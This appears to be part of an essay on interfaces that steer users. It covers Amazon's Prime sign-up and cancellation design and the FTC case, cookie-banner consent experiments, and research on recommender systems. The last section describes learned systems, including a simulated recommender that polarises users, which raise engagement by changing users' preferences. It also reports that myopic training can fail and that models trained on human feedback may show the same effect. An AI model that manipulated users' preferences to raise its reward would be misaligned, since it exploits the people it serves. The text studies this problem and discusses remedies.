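Participants made one-off decisions about an invented product, and some may have paid less attention to the survey than they would to their own shopping, so the exact percentages probably do not carry over to a real shop. The experiment still makes it hard to argue that customers reliably punish steering, and Amazon's own tests support the same conclusion.

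### How customers joined Prime

Amazon Prime is a subscription that includes faster delivery, video and music. In 2023 it cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year in the United States and brought in $25 billion a year in fees, according to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023). The FTC sued Amazon that June under a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices and under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). ROSCA requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms, get consent and provide a simple way to cancel.

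The complaint gives only the FTC's side. Its pictures of the screens leave little doubt about what customers saw, but no jury ruled on its allegations about how many customers were misled or what Amazon's managers intended.

Most people who joined Prime did so while buying something else. Before they reached the checkout, Amazon showed them a page that they could not skip. In 2018 this page had an orange button at the bottom right labeled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", which started a free trial of Prime that would turn into a paid subscription. Amazon enrolled customers who clicked the button even if they then abandoned their purchase. To refuse, they had to find a blue text link at the bottom left that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The monthly price was in small print at the bottom of the page.

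The button relies on online shoppers' habit of clicking the large coloured button to continue. The FTC alleges that Amazon had known since at least 2018 that some customers clicked the button expecting only to proceed with their order. The button's wording is true, since the trial includes free delivery, but it leaves out that the customer is starting a subscription. The wording of the link is an example of confirmshaming.

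Another version of the checkout, more like the airline's ticked box, listed several delivery options and pre-selected the fastest, which came with a Prime trial. On a later page the customer could accept or decline the trial, but the total on the final page left out the subscription's price. On phones, customers often had to scroll down to see the price and renewal terms.

The FTC also says Amazon steered customers who wanted only Prime Video, a cheaper subscription, towards the full Prime package. The orange button on the Prime Video page led to full Prime, and customers had to click a grey "change" box to get Prime Video alone. After they signed up, Amazon took them straight to the films, so they might not notice they had bought the full package.

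### Six clicks to leave

Customers could join with one or two clicks. From 2016 until about April 2023, leaving took at least six on a computer, spread over four pages with fifteen options. Amazon's internal name for the process was "Iliad", after Homer's poem about the long war at Troy. The FTC describes the steps as follows:

1. **The membership page.** The customer opened the account menu, found "Prime Membership" as the eleventh item in the third column, and clicked "Manage Membership". She then clicked "End Membership", which did not end it but opened the Iliad process.
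2. **A look back.** The next page invited her to review her "journey with Prime" and advertised its services. The links to those services took her out of the process. At the bottom she could choose "Remind Me Later", "Continue to Cancel" or "Keep My Benefits".
3. **Cheaper plans.** Amazon offered annual payment, or discounts for students and people on government assistance, and put a warning icon beside a notice about what she would lose. The same choices appeared again at the bottom.
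4. **Five options.** She could ask for a reminder, keep the membership, pause it, end it at the next billing date, or "End Now". This last option, at the bottom of the page, was the only one that cancelled immediately.

Cancelling Prime on a phone took at least eight clicks on eight pages. People who had joined through a Fire TV could not cancel there. If they contacted customer service instead, staff had to direct them to the online process, even though the staff could cancel a membership themselves, according to an FTC press release.

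The FTC somewhat overstates its case by stressing that only one of the five final options cancelled immediately. Many customers who want to leave would be satisfied with ending at the next billing date, because they have already paid for the month. The offers on the third page could also be useful to someone who found Prime too expensive, since paying annually saves about $41 a year at 2023 prices.

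But the same pages kept some people from cancelling without persuading them to stay. An Amazon working group found that customers had trouble locating the cancellation process, and that some left it early because they mistakenly believed they had cancelled. The FTC adds that some people who entered the process and remained members used no Prime services in the next 30 days. Anyone persuaded by the page about benefits would probably have used at least one of them. Amazon measured the process's success by how many cancellations it prevented, so it counted these customers as successes along with those it had persuaded.

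### What staff knew, and what happened when they made the page clearer

Most of the FTC's evidence of what Amazon knew comes from the company's own documents. In surveys, some customers said they cancelled because they had never meant to sign up. A staff newsletter called accidental sign-ups "well documented". In July 2020, an employee told Jamil Ghani, a vice-president in charge of Prime, that an unexpected $12.99 charge could be a family's grocery money. In a draft memorandum late that year, designers and researchers wrote that Amazon used techniques "designed to mislead or trick users". Employees also called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer", according to Mondaq's *FTC's Historic $2.5 Billion Settlement with Amazon over Deceptive Prime Subscription Practices*.

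Two parts of Amazon disagreed about how to handle accidental Prime sign-ups, and employees in both were doing what the company rewarded. Amazon judged its Prime organisation largely by the number of subscribers, and its Shopping Design organisation partly by how many customer frustrations it removed. Shopping Design wanted to stop the accidental sign-ups but had no authority over the checkout pages.

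In 2018 an Amazon project called Lucent tested clearer wording on a small share of American customers. The team changed "Get FREE two-day shipping" to "Start your 30-day FREE trial" and the option to decline to "No Thanks". They also moved the price and the renewal terms out of the small print. Fewer people signed up. At a meeting that September, executives considered how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones, and the Prime organisation ended the project.

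Shopping Design then took the dispute to Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice-president with authority over both groups. At a meeting in June 2019, Neil Lindsay, who then ran Prime, raised what he called the "scary" idea of making it as easy to decline Prime as to join. Grandinetti told the Prime organisation to improve the pages, but only "while not hurting signups".

The staff came closest to succeeding in September 2020. Amazon replaced the refusal link with a "No thanks" button, showed the price outside the terms and conditions, and mentioned Prime or the free trial on the button for joining. Subscriptions fell again, and by November Prime was clearly going to miss its financial goals. In December Lindsay and Ghani decided to restore the old version. Ghani wrote in January 2021 that the abandoned changes had been near the "minimum bar" for the improvements they wanted.

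These results show that the unclear design raised subscriptions, but not that all the extra subscribers joined by accident. Clearer pages might also have put off people who would have tried Prime, liked it and kept it. Lindsay made a similar argument when designers asked him about dark patterns. According to the FTC, he said that even people who had joined unknowingly would see what a great programme it was and stay, so Amazon was "okay" with the situation. The key percentages are blacked out in the public version of the complaint, so outsiders cannot tell how much subscriptions fell.

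Amazon could have checked Lindsay's argument by seeing whether accidental members used what they were paying for. In September 2020 it estimated how many subscribers were unaware of their membership. Another internal memorandum acknowledged that such customers could go through several billing cycles without using any benefits. The FTC alleges that Amazon knew who nearly all of them were, but gave refunds only to those who noticed the charges and complained.

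Most of this was not visible from outside Amazon. In March 2021 the FTC demanded documents from the company, and a year later it had received fewer than 9,000. Business Insider then published leaked information about the sign-up and cancellation pages, which showed the FTC that it was missing important material. The FTC accuses Amazon of proposing search terms that led away from key documents and of marking ordinary business discussions as legally privileged. Amazon began to simplify cancellation in the European Union in 2021, under pressure from regulators there and from the FTC, and in the United States two years later.

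### The ruling, the defence and the settlement

Judge John Chun decided part of the case on 17 September 2025, before the trial. He found that Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting customers' billing information before disclosing all the important terms of Prime. Amazon had argued that it disclosed the terms at the same time as it obtained consent to use the billing information, but Chun rejected this argument, Courthouse News reported. He wrote that collecting the information first "violates the plain text of ROSCA", according to MLex's *FTC scores key summary judgment win against Amazon* (2025).

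This finding is narrower than the FTC's main accusation, because a company can disclose its terms too late without tricking anybody. Chun left the jury to decide whether cancellation was simple. This was in dispute because, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), the "End Membership" button did not end the membership, and customers had to confirm three more times that they wanted to leave. Chun also rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague to apply. He held that two of the three executives would be liable for any violations by Amazon, because they had known of the alleged problems or been recklessly indifferent to them.

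The trial began on 22 September, and the parties settled three days later. Amazon stated that it and its executives "have always followed the law" (Smith, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*, 2025). It said it also worked very hard to make joining and cancelling clear and simple, and that Prime offered substantial value to many millions of loyal members (Axios, *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit*, 2025). Amazon, Lindsay and Ghani neither admit nor deny the allegations, except where the court order specifically states otherwise (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment*, 2025). The case against Grandinetti was dismissed, and the settlement lasts ten years (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*).

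Amazon agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1 billion and to put $1.5 billion into a fund for customers. The FTC estimates that unwanted enrolment or obstructed cancellation affected 35 million people, so the fund would come to about $43 each. Customers were to get their fees back automatically, up to $51, if they had joined through one of the disputed pages between June 2019 and June 2025 and had used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. The cap is less than the price of four months' membership at the 2023 rate. Others who had used at most ten benefits could submit a claim. Any money left in the fund goes back to Amazon.

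The order also requires Amazon to provide a clear way to decline Prime, mention Prime on the button for joining, and state the price and the automatic renewal on the sign-up page. Amazon must let people cancel through the same medium they used to join, by a method that is not difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming. Amazon staff had introduced several of these changes in September 2020, but Lindsay and Ghani reversed them.

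### Who was responsible for the design, and who gained from it

Amazon's leadership set the objective of gaining more Prime subscribers, an ordinary commercial goal that honest advertising or better service would also have advanced. But Amazon judged the Prime organisation by a number that included accidental members as well as willing ones. One internal memorandum from 2020 stated that clearer pages would reduce membership to "intentional and genuine members", and that such projects had therefore always ranked too low to go ahead.

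The FTC's complaint focuses on the executives who kept the designs rather than on whoever first drew them. The original designer of the orange button may have been thinking only about free delivery, and repeated testing can select a misleading design without anyone recognising that it misleads. Amazon's managers, however, had test results comparing a confusing page with a clearer one, and their own researchers had explained why the confusing one won. If the FTC's account is right, they deliberately kept the confusing page from 2018 at the latest, whatever the reasons for creating it.

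According to the documents the FTC quotes, designers, researchers and executives all knew about the problem, and Chun's ruling on the two executives partly supports this. Customers who had joined by accident were unaware of it, and regulators learned of it only after they demanded documents and employees leaked others. Several employees argued over several years for something close to the ideal of interfaces that do not steer their users. Their superiors sometimes agreed in principle but would not accept losing subscribers.

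Amazon gained membership fees and extra sales, since members spend more in its shop than other customers do. It lost some of this in the settlement, though $2.5 billion is only about a tenth of what the FTC says Prime earns from fees in a year. Customers who wanted Prime lost little from the confusing page and may have saved a moment at the checkout. Those who did not want it paid monthly charges small enough that some did not notice them for a year.

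## Cookie banners and the objection that no interface is neutral

The public cannot see the figures from Amazon's tests of clearer sign-up pages, but researchers have published results from similar tests of cookie banners. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and advertisers use cookies to track what people do online. European law requires a site to get consent before it stores any cookie that it does not strictly need. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, set a stricter standard for that consent. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) report in *(Un)informed Consent* that about 62% of popular websites in the EU showed a consent notice by mid-2018. They examined 1,000 of these notices and found that about 96% offered visitors no choice at first sight, or only a button to agree.

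Cookie banners are a good test of the strongest objection to the thesis that interfaces left the choice to users only where designers held back from steering them. A banner has to appear somewhere on the screen, one of its options has to come first, and something has to happen when a visitor ignores it. If such details affect what people choose, perhaps every interface steers its users, and designers could never have met the ideal of not steering.

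### What changed people's answers

Utz and colleagues tested their notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website between November 2018 and March 2019. Most visitors had come from a search engine to read about a product. The researchers did not ask for consent to the experiment beforehand, because they wanted to see how people normally behave.

The researchers first varied only the notice's position, in a test with 14,135 visitors. The notice had equally prominent buttons to accept or decline cookies. When it appeared in a box at the bottom left of the screen, 37.1% of visitors responded, compared with 9.6% for a bar along the bottom and 2.9% for a bar along the top. They think the box got more responses because it covered the text people were trying to read. Overall, more visitors accepted than declined.

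In the next experiment, 36,530 visitors saw notices at the bottom left that offered different choices. Some offered only "Accept". Among mobile users, 50.8% clicked it when it was a coloured button, compared with 39.2% when it was a plain text link.

Other notices had a separate box for each purpose, such as analytics or marketing, or for each company. Around 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were empty. Most of the remaining visitors ignored the notice. Among those who either accepted or declined every purpose, 83.55% accepted when the boxes were ticked and 0.16% when they were empty. Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent notices, gave the researchers records from about 2,000 other websites, where the corresponding figures were 98.84% and 5.59%.

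A third experiment, with 32,225 visitors, varied the notice's text. Mentioning "cookies" rather than "your data" made little difference, and a link to the privacy policy had no significant effect on how many people responded.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues studied fewer people more closely. They recruited 40 people in the United States, where real European notices were less likely to interfere, and installed a browser extension that showed them a consent notice on every fourth page they visited. Each participant saw eight designs, four times each, over four days to three weeks.

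Removing the "reject all" button from the first page, so that people had to open a second page to refuse, raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing the purposes or the companies on the first page lowered it by 9 to 20 points. The rate of acceptance did not differ between banners, which leave the page usable, and barriers, which block it until the visitor answers. But participants ignored banners 106 times and barriers only 28 times.

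The study had 40 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain. For barriers, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of removing the button runs from about 15 to 29 points. Most participants were young and had a degree, and the researchers recruited them mainly through a computer science department's mailing list. Such people probably understand consent notices better than most, so the effect on the general public could be larger. Afterwards, 25 participants explained why their answers had not fully matched the settings they wanted, most often citing the design of the notice.

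### Which of these effects a designer could avoid

The designer of a cookie notice has to decide where to put it, whether it should block the page, and how much detail to show first. Each of these decisions affects how people respond, and even a designer who wants to influence nobody has to make them.

Designers don't have to move "reject all" to a second page or colour only the "Accept" button. In September 2019 Nouwens and colleagues scanned the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom and found 680 with readable notices from five major suppliers. Half of these sites had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% had one that took no more clicks to reach than "accept all". Four of the five suppliers had some customers whose notices met the researchers' basic legal conditions, so other sites using those suppliers could have built a fairer notice with the same software.

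Pre-ticked boxes are harder to classify. A box has to start either ticked or empty, and that choice had a larger effect than anything else in the two studies, so it supports the objection that no interface is neutral better than the position of the notice does.

Even when a design choice is unavoidable, the designer can make it with its results in mind. Visitors who overlook a cookie notice count as consenting if the site treats silence as consent, but not if it requires them to click "Accept". Nearly a third of the sites in the British scan counted something other than a clear answer as consent, such as scrolling or visiting the site, although European law does not. Almost all of these sites used banners, which people ignore more often than barriers. The sites therefore gain when visitors overlook the question, though this does not prove that anybody chose banners for that reason.

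Nouwens and colleagues could not tell whether the suppliers, who designed the notices, or the site owners, who adjusted the settings, had caused the illegal designs. Site owners wanted consent because it lets them earn money from targeted advertising. Visitors often did not know what their choice meant. In a survey by Utz and colleagues, 28 of 94 people thought that declining cookies would keep them out of the website.

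### The objection step by step

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call a person who arranges other people's options a "choice architect". *Choice Architecture* (2012), a chapter they wrote with John Balz, describes a hypothetical director of food services for a city's schools. She discovers that children eat more of whatever is at eye level or at either end of the line. She has to put the food in some order, so she has to decide what to do with this knowledge.

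Johan Redström, a design researcher, went further. Redström (2006), in *Persuasive Design*, argued that all design is inherently persuasive. Together, these ideas support an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every interface presents its options in some arrangement, and some outcome follows if the user does nothing.
2. The arrangement affects what people choose.
3. No arrangement simply reveals what people would have chosen without it.
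4. Therefore every interface steers its users.

**Some arrangement is unavoidable.** Thaler and Sunstein call defaults "unavoidable" because some rule must cover the person who does nothing. They allow an exception called required choice, in which an installer, for example, could leave all its boxes empty and not continue until the user ticks one. In Illinois, drivers renewing their licences have to say whether they want to be organ donors, and 60% sign up, compared with a national average of 38%. But people often find required choice a nuisance and would prefer a good default, especially for complicated decisions. Even a form without a default has to put one answer first, so the exception does little to weaken the claim that some arrangement is unavoidable.

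Experiments on cookie banners support the premise that the arrangement of an interface matters, though not for every detail. Thaler and Sunstein advise designers to assume, as a rule of thumb, that "everything matters". In the experiments, however, the link to the privacy policy and the choice between a banner and a barrier had no measurable effect on the outcomes the researchers tested.

No arrangement reveals what people really want. The food director cannot arrange the food so that children pick what they would choose on their own, because what they choose depends on the arrangement. Similarly, in the German experiment, more visitors accepted cookies than declined them when offered two buttons, but hardly anyone accepted all cookies when that meant ticking several boxes. Neither result is obviously the visitors' true preference.

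Some people, however, have firm preferences. Utz and colleagues found that about as many visitors declined when they had to clear several boxes as when they could click one button. One of the 40 participants in the American study refused every time, no matter how much effort it took. The banner's design probably influences people most when they do not care much or are thinking about something else.

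**Influence amounts to steering.** Redström's argument concerns this last step. He points out that a designer could always have made an object differently, so each object is a kind of argument for one way of doing things. The architect Alvar Aalto, for example, designed an armchair for tuberculosis patients with a back that puts them in a posture that eases breathing. Redström responds to Fogg's example of the rainstorm by arguing that the umbrella itself changes how people behave in the rain, and that its designer intended this.

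Redström acknowledges that if all design persuades, the word "persuasion" loses some of its meaning. His hardest case is a chair called Do Hit, which the buyer must finish with a sledgehammer. He leaves open whether its designer gave up persuading people to sit a certain way or found another way to make an argument.

Every interface influences its users, but it does not follow that every interface steers them. Steering is influence towards an outcome that the system or its owner favours. If a school's food director arranges the dishes at random, she still affects what the children eat, but she does not steer them, because the order favours no outcome that she wants.

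### Choosing an arrangement for its effect

Designers who cannot avoid influencing people can still decline to choose an arrangement for the answer it produces. They don't have to order the options at random, which is rarely practical. Thaler and Sunstein note that a cafeteria could hardly scatter the ingredients of a salad along the line. If a website lists insurers alphabetically, the first one may get more customers as a result, but the site starts to steer on purpose when it moves the insurer that pays the highest commission to the top.

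Thaler and Sunstein similarly distinguish helpful defaults, such as a standard installation for people who would struggle with a custom one, from self-serving defaults, such as signing users up for promotional email. They list favouring the suppliers who pay the largest bribes among the food director's options, but they do not defend it. Their argument that influence is unavoidable therefore does not excuse a company that uses influence for profit.

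They share the non-steering ideal's objection to self-serving influence, such as arranging food to earn a commission, but disagree with it about what should replace that influence. They want choice architects to use their influence to make people's lives better, and think the food director should probably arrange the food for the children's benefit. Under the non-steering ideal, she should not choose that aim for them.

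A designer's reasons are hard to check from outside, and "for its effect" is ambiguous. Utz and colleagues put their later notices at the bottom left because people responded to them most often there. They chose the position for its effect, but they wanted people to respond whether they accepted or declined. A site owner who chose the same position to get more acceptances would be steering users, even though the layout was identical.

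### Hidden influence and equal effort

Another reply looks at how the influence works. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) set out to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion more thoroughly than they thought earlier writers had. One of their opening examples is a report that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless". In a related article, they define manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions.

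An alphabetical list meets at most one of the two parts of this definition. Its readers may not notice that the order affects them, but nobody is exploiting a weakness. A pre-ticked box that a site owner hopes visitors will overlook meets both parts, as does a banner that puts the option to refuse on a second page because the owner expects people to be in a hurry. On this account, an interface can influence its users without manipulating them. But the account does not cover all steering, because a brightly coloured "Accept" button is in plain view and still raises acceptance.

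Equal effort is easier to check, because anyone can count clicks without knowing what the designer intended. Nouwens and colleagues considered a notice minimally lawful only if rejecting everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, consent required a clear act, and no boxes for optional tracking were pre-ticked. Only 11.8% of the 680 sites met all three conditions.

A banner with "Accept all" on its first page and "Reject all" on its second clearly fails the test, because accepting takes one click and refusing takes at least two. The owner could fix it by adding a "Reject all" button to the first page. *Cookiescanner* (2023) links a €150 million fine for Google to a design of this kind. Amazon Prime would also have failed, since leaving took several more clicks than joining.

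Clicks are only a rough measure of effort. A notice can pass a test that only counts clicks even if it has a bright "Accept" button and a pale "Reject" button, or words the refusal to make people feel guilty. An adviser to the EU's highest court took a stricter view in 2019, writing that the two actions should, "optically in particular, be presented on an equal footing".

The test is unclear about what should happen when a visitor ignores the notice. Doing nothing takes no effort, so whichever outcome follows is easier to reach than the other. A site could require everyone to answer, but participants in the American study already complained that notices got in their way. A list of boxes raises the same difficulty, because refusing is easier if the boxes start empty and accepting is easier if they start ticked.

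A designer therefore needs some other reason for choosing a default, such as what users expect or who benefits. According to Utz and colleagues, people in their survey thought the site would collect no data unless they made a decision, though the survey had only 110 participants, all volunteers. As for who benefits, unticked boxes influence visitors strongly, but away from what the site's owner wants, so the owner is not using them to steer. The GDPR settles this case by ruling out pre-ticked boxes.

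Organ donation is a harder case, because the official who designs the form does not profit from either answer, and a default in either direction would decide the matter for many people. Thaler and Sunstein think required choice has considerable appeal here. Everyone has to answer, so either choice takes the same effort.

### What early software could not do

The opposite objection is that many early interfaces did not steer their users, but their designers deserve no credit for it. Shneiderman's film-search tool, FilmFinder, as he presented it, had no model of its user and no goal of increasing sales, so it could not have learned which layout sold the most films. On this view, its behaviour should not be called a commitment, because it could not have behaved otherwise.

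This is true of learned steering. A system can find a steering tactic only if it has a measure of success, a way to vary what it does, and a record of how people respond. Tools that lacked these did not learn to steer because the technology did not allow it. Horvitz's LookOut came closer in 1999 because it estimated what its user wanted, but it had no company metric to raise.

Designers can steer users with simple technology. Any programmer who could draw a menu could put the most profitable item first, tick a box in advance, or grey out an option that still worked. Fogg's example of the misleading installer shows that people were already thinking about such tactics in 1998. If designers could have used these tactics and did not, technical limits do not explain why.

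Designers who followed the guidelines may not have done so out of commitment either. A company that sold boxed software had little to gain from what buyers clicked after the sale, so some designers may never have had a reason to break the guidelines. Better evidence of commitment comes from people who did have a reason, such as the Amazon employees who argued for clearer pages even though these would lose the company subscribers.

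The thesis therefore holds only in a narrower form. Interfaces have always influenced their users, so designers could never have promised a neutral one. They could promise not to choose a design because it produced the answer their employer wanted, but this promise meant something only if the employer stood to gain from breaking it. The makers of early tools did not need a similar promise about tactics that software might find on its own, so a team that adopts their guidelines today must still decide how to handle such tactics.

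## A/B tests and recommender systems that find steering tactics

An A/B test shows different versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of users, and the company keeps the version that scores better. A designer may promise not to choose a layout because of the answer it leads users to give, but that promise covers less when test results determine the layout.

Suppose the airline's designer finds the booking form cluttered and tries printing the price of the pre-ticked insurance in paler grey. Half the customers see the old form and half see the new one. More people overlook the paler price, so insurance sales rise and the airline keeps the new form. The airline has adopted a form that conceals the price better, though nobody there had thought of concealing it.

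A/B testing is therefore a kind of search, in which people propose variants and keep the one that scores best on a chosen metric. Each winner is then tested against the next variant, so a long run of tests can end in a design that nobody would have proposed at the start. Amazon's staff had worked out why their confusing sign-up page beat the clearer one, but the search works just as well when nobody understands why a variant wins.

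Large companies routinely search this way. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities knew about such tests. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, most of them lasting between three days and three months. The experts added that test results are only one input to a decision and that managers often want to know why a combined metric moved, but a company running that many experiments can hardly investigate every winning version.

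A metric can also improve when the product gets worse. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a case at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which poorer results sharply increased distinct queries per user because people had to search more often to find what they wanted. A team that judged its work by queries per user would have kept the poorer results.

### Ten items and one user

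A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user. It also generates the variants to be tested, which people do in an A/B test. With 20 articles and ten places to fill, it has about ten trillion possible sequences if articles can repeat, and it can give every user a different one. Training makes the system more likely to produce the sequences that earn clicks, without any employee writing them down.

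An invented example shows how such a system can come to change its user. A recommender has two kinds of item, calm and outrage. The user initially prefers calm items, clicking on them with probability 0.5 and on outrage items with probability 0.3. But a single outrage item changes her, and from then on she clicks on outrage items with probability 0.8 and on calm items with probability 0.2.

If the recommender shows her only one item, she is more likely to click a calm one. If it shows her ten, ten calm items earn 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 expected clicks, while ten outrage items earn 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5. The first outrage item earns 0.2 fewer expected clicks than a calm one would, but the second earns 0.3 more.

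| Items shown | Expected clicks, all calm | Expected clicks, all outrage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 23.5 |

A system that maximises clicks over ten items will change what its user wants if it has enough data to discover that doing so gets more clicks, even though changing her is not part of its objective. A change in a user's preferences caused by the system's own behaviour is called an induced preference shift.

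An A/B test between the two sequences would produce the same results. A company that stopped the test after one item would choose the calm sequence, and one that waited for ten would choose the outrage sequence. The length of the test acts as a planning horizon, even if the people who set it considered only statistical reliability.

Asking the user would not settle which sequence is better for her, because the items she sees change what she prefers. She would choose calm items before the test and outrage items after seeing ten of them. The company could then truthfully report that its users prefer what they now see.

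The designer could instead subtract a penalty for changing the user. Outrage leads by 2.5 clicks over ten items, so any penalty above 2.5 reverses the choice. But the lead over *H* items is 0.3*H* − 0.5, which grows with the length of the sequence. A penalty of 3 is enough for ten items but far too small for thirty, where outrage leads by 8.5.

### The general form

The example has four parts that any such system shares. The user has a state *u*, which determines what she will click. The system takes an action *a* by showing her an item, and receives a reward *r*(*u*, *a*), such as a click. The horizon *H* is the number of steps over which the system adds up its rewards. Training searches for a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next item, that maximises

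expected total = E[*r*(*u*₁, *a*₁) + *r*(*u*₂, *a*₂) + … + *r*(*u*_H, *a*_H)]

where each new state *u*ₜ₊₁ depends on the previous state *u*ₜ and on the item *a*ₜ that the system showed. When *H* is 1, the effect of an item on the user's later state makes no difference to the total. When *H* is larger, an item that moves the user into a more rewarding state is worth more than the click it earns. The total does not register whether the system got more clicks by learning what she liked or by changing it.

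Many systems use a discount factor γ instead of a fixed horizon, so that a reward *k* steps away counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. If the calm and outrage sequences run on indefinitely, the outrage sequence has the higher discounted total whenever γ is above 0.4.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward, is the usual way to maximize such a total. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, point out that a system trained this way has only partial information about its user. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the pictures. The system has identical records for both, although Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

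Recommendations can change these hidden interests, which affects later clicks and therefore the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a system exploits this influence. They define it by comparison with an imaginary world in which recommendations have no effect on what users want. A system is tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy in that world. The outrage sequence meets this definition, because a recommender that could not change the user's interests would show her calm items at any horizon.

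### How selection can bring back a hidden incentive

A company might try to avoid the problem by training its recommender to consider only the next click. Researchers call such a system myopic. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether myopic systems stay myopic.

They call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the score, and revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training. Myopic training is supposed to keep the incentive to change users hidden. To check this, they built very simple tests in which a learner could do better in future by changing its own circumstances.

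In one of these tests, a program plays a repeated game against its own previous choice, cooperating or defecting in each round. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in that round and raises it by one point in the next. A program that maximizes only its current reward should always defect, and programs with ordinary training almost always learned to do so.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. A learner that happens to cooperate collects higher rewards in later rounds, so the outer loop copies it, even though its own training never favours cooperation. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, even though only the selection procedure had changed and the rewards were the same.

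Cooperation also occurred without an outer loop selecting for it. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating in three of five runs, although the researchers had set its discount factor to zero so that it would ignore future rewards. Its current choice tended to match its previous one, so cooperating appeared to bring an immediate reward. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not guarantee a myopic system.

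The outer loop resembles a platform's A/B tests of its recommenders. Suppose a platform trains several versions to predict only the next click, tests them for a month, and keeps the one with the most clicks overall. The month's total includes clicks from people whom the earlier recommendations changed. Krueger and colleagues did not test this arrangement. In their experiments, failures became more common with larger populations and more frequent selection, so the effect may be weaker on a platform, which typically compares a few finished versions.

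Researchers built a toy news recommender that chose which type of article to put at the top of the page and learned to predict what users would click. They designed the simulation so that users became more interested in whatever topic was at the top, and used the service more when that article appealed to them and less when it didn't. The recommender could therefore improve its accuracy in two unintended ways, by changing users' interests or by driving away users whose clicks were hard to predict.

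Over 20 trials, the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, typically narrowing to a single type within a few hundred steps. Compared with ordinary training at the same level of accuracy, the outer loop caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

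Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that none of them benefits from its earlier actions. It largely removed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news recommender. They warn that the problem can arise in any system trained on human feedback, which would include language models trained on users' ratings.

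### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied the tactic a recommender system would find. Their recommender offered each simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for instance, initially clicked on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1.

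The simulation's one rule about how people change was that seeing an article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies of social media in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, though they stress that they simplified it greatly.

They trained the recommender by Q-learning to maximise clicks. With left-wing users it settled on a strategy in three stages:

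1. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses revealed what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked but which pushed them further to the left.
3. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing articles, which they were now much more likely to click.

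The system did the reverse with right-wing users. It recommended what the centrist already liked, since the rule did not affect him. It used the same three stages on four kinds of user that were not in its training. Nobody designed this strategy, although Kasirzadeh and Evans built in the weakness that it exploits.

They also compared the recommender with a crude alternative that picked articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best. This alternative earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans infer that other policies could have matched the learned one without exploiting the user, and that training still kept returning to the harmful one. But, as they acknowledge, the random articles included some from the opposing side, so the alternative also polarised its users a little. The comparison therefore does not measure how much a company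 would lose by polarising no one.

### Predicting a shift and penalising it

A designer who wants to penalise a recommender system for shifting users' preferences needs to predict the shifts and decide which are unwelcome. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for each.

To predict how people would change under a new recommender, they train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model estimates a user's present preferences, predicts her next choice, adds that choice to her history and repeats. A designer can use it to simulate the changes before any real person sees the new recommender. The method must assume how preferences lead to choices, because nobody can observe preferences directly.

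To decide which shifts are unwelcome, Carroll and colleagues avoid defining a good change. They define some "safe" ones and treat large departures from them with suspicion. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is how her preferences would have developed if a recommender had shown her items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. They add both to the objective:

engagement under current preferences + ν₁ × engagement under initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement under natural preferences

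The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the baselines count. A recommender that greatly changes a user's preferences may score well on the first term, but it scores poorly on the others if she would not have wanted what it shows at the start, or would not want it now without the recommender's influence.

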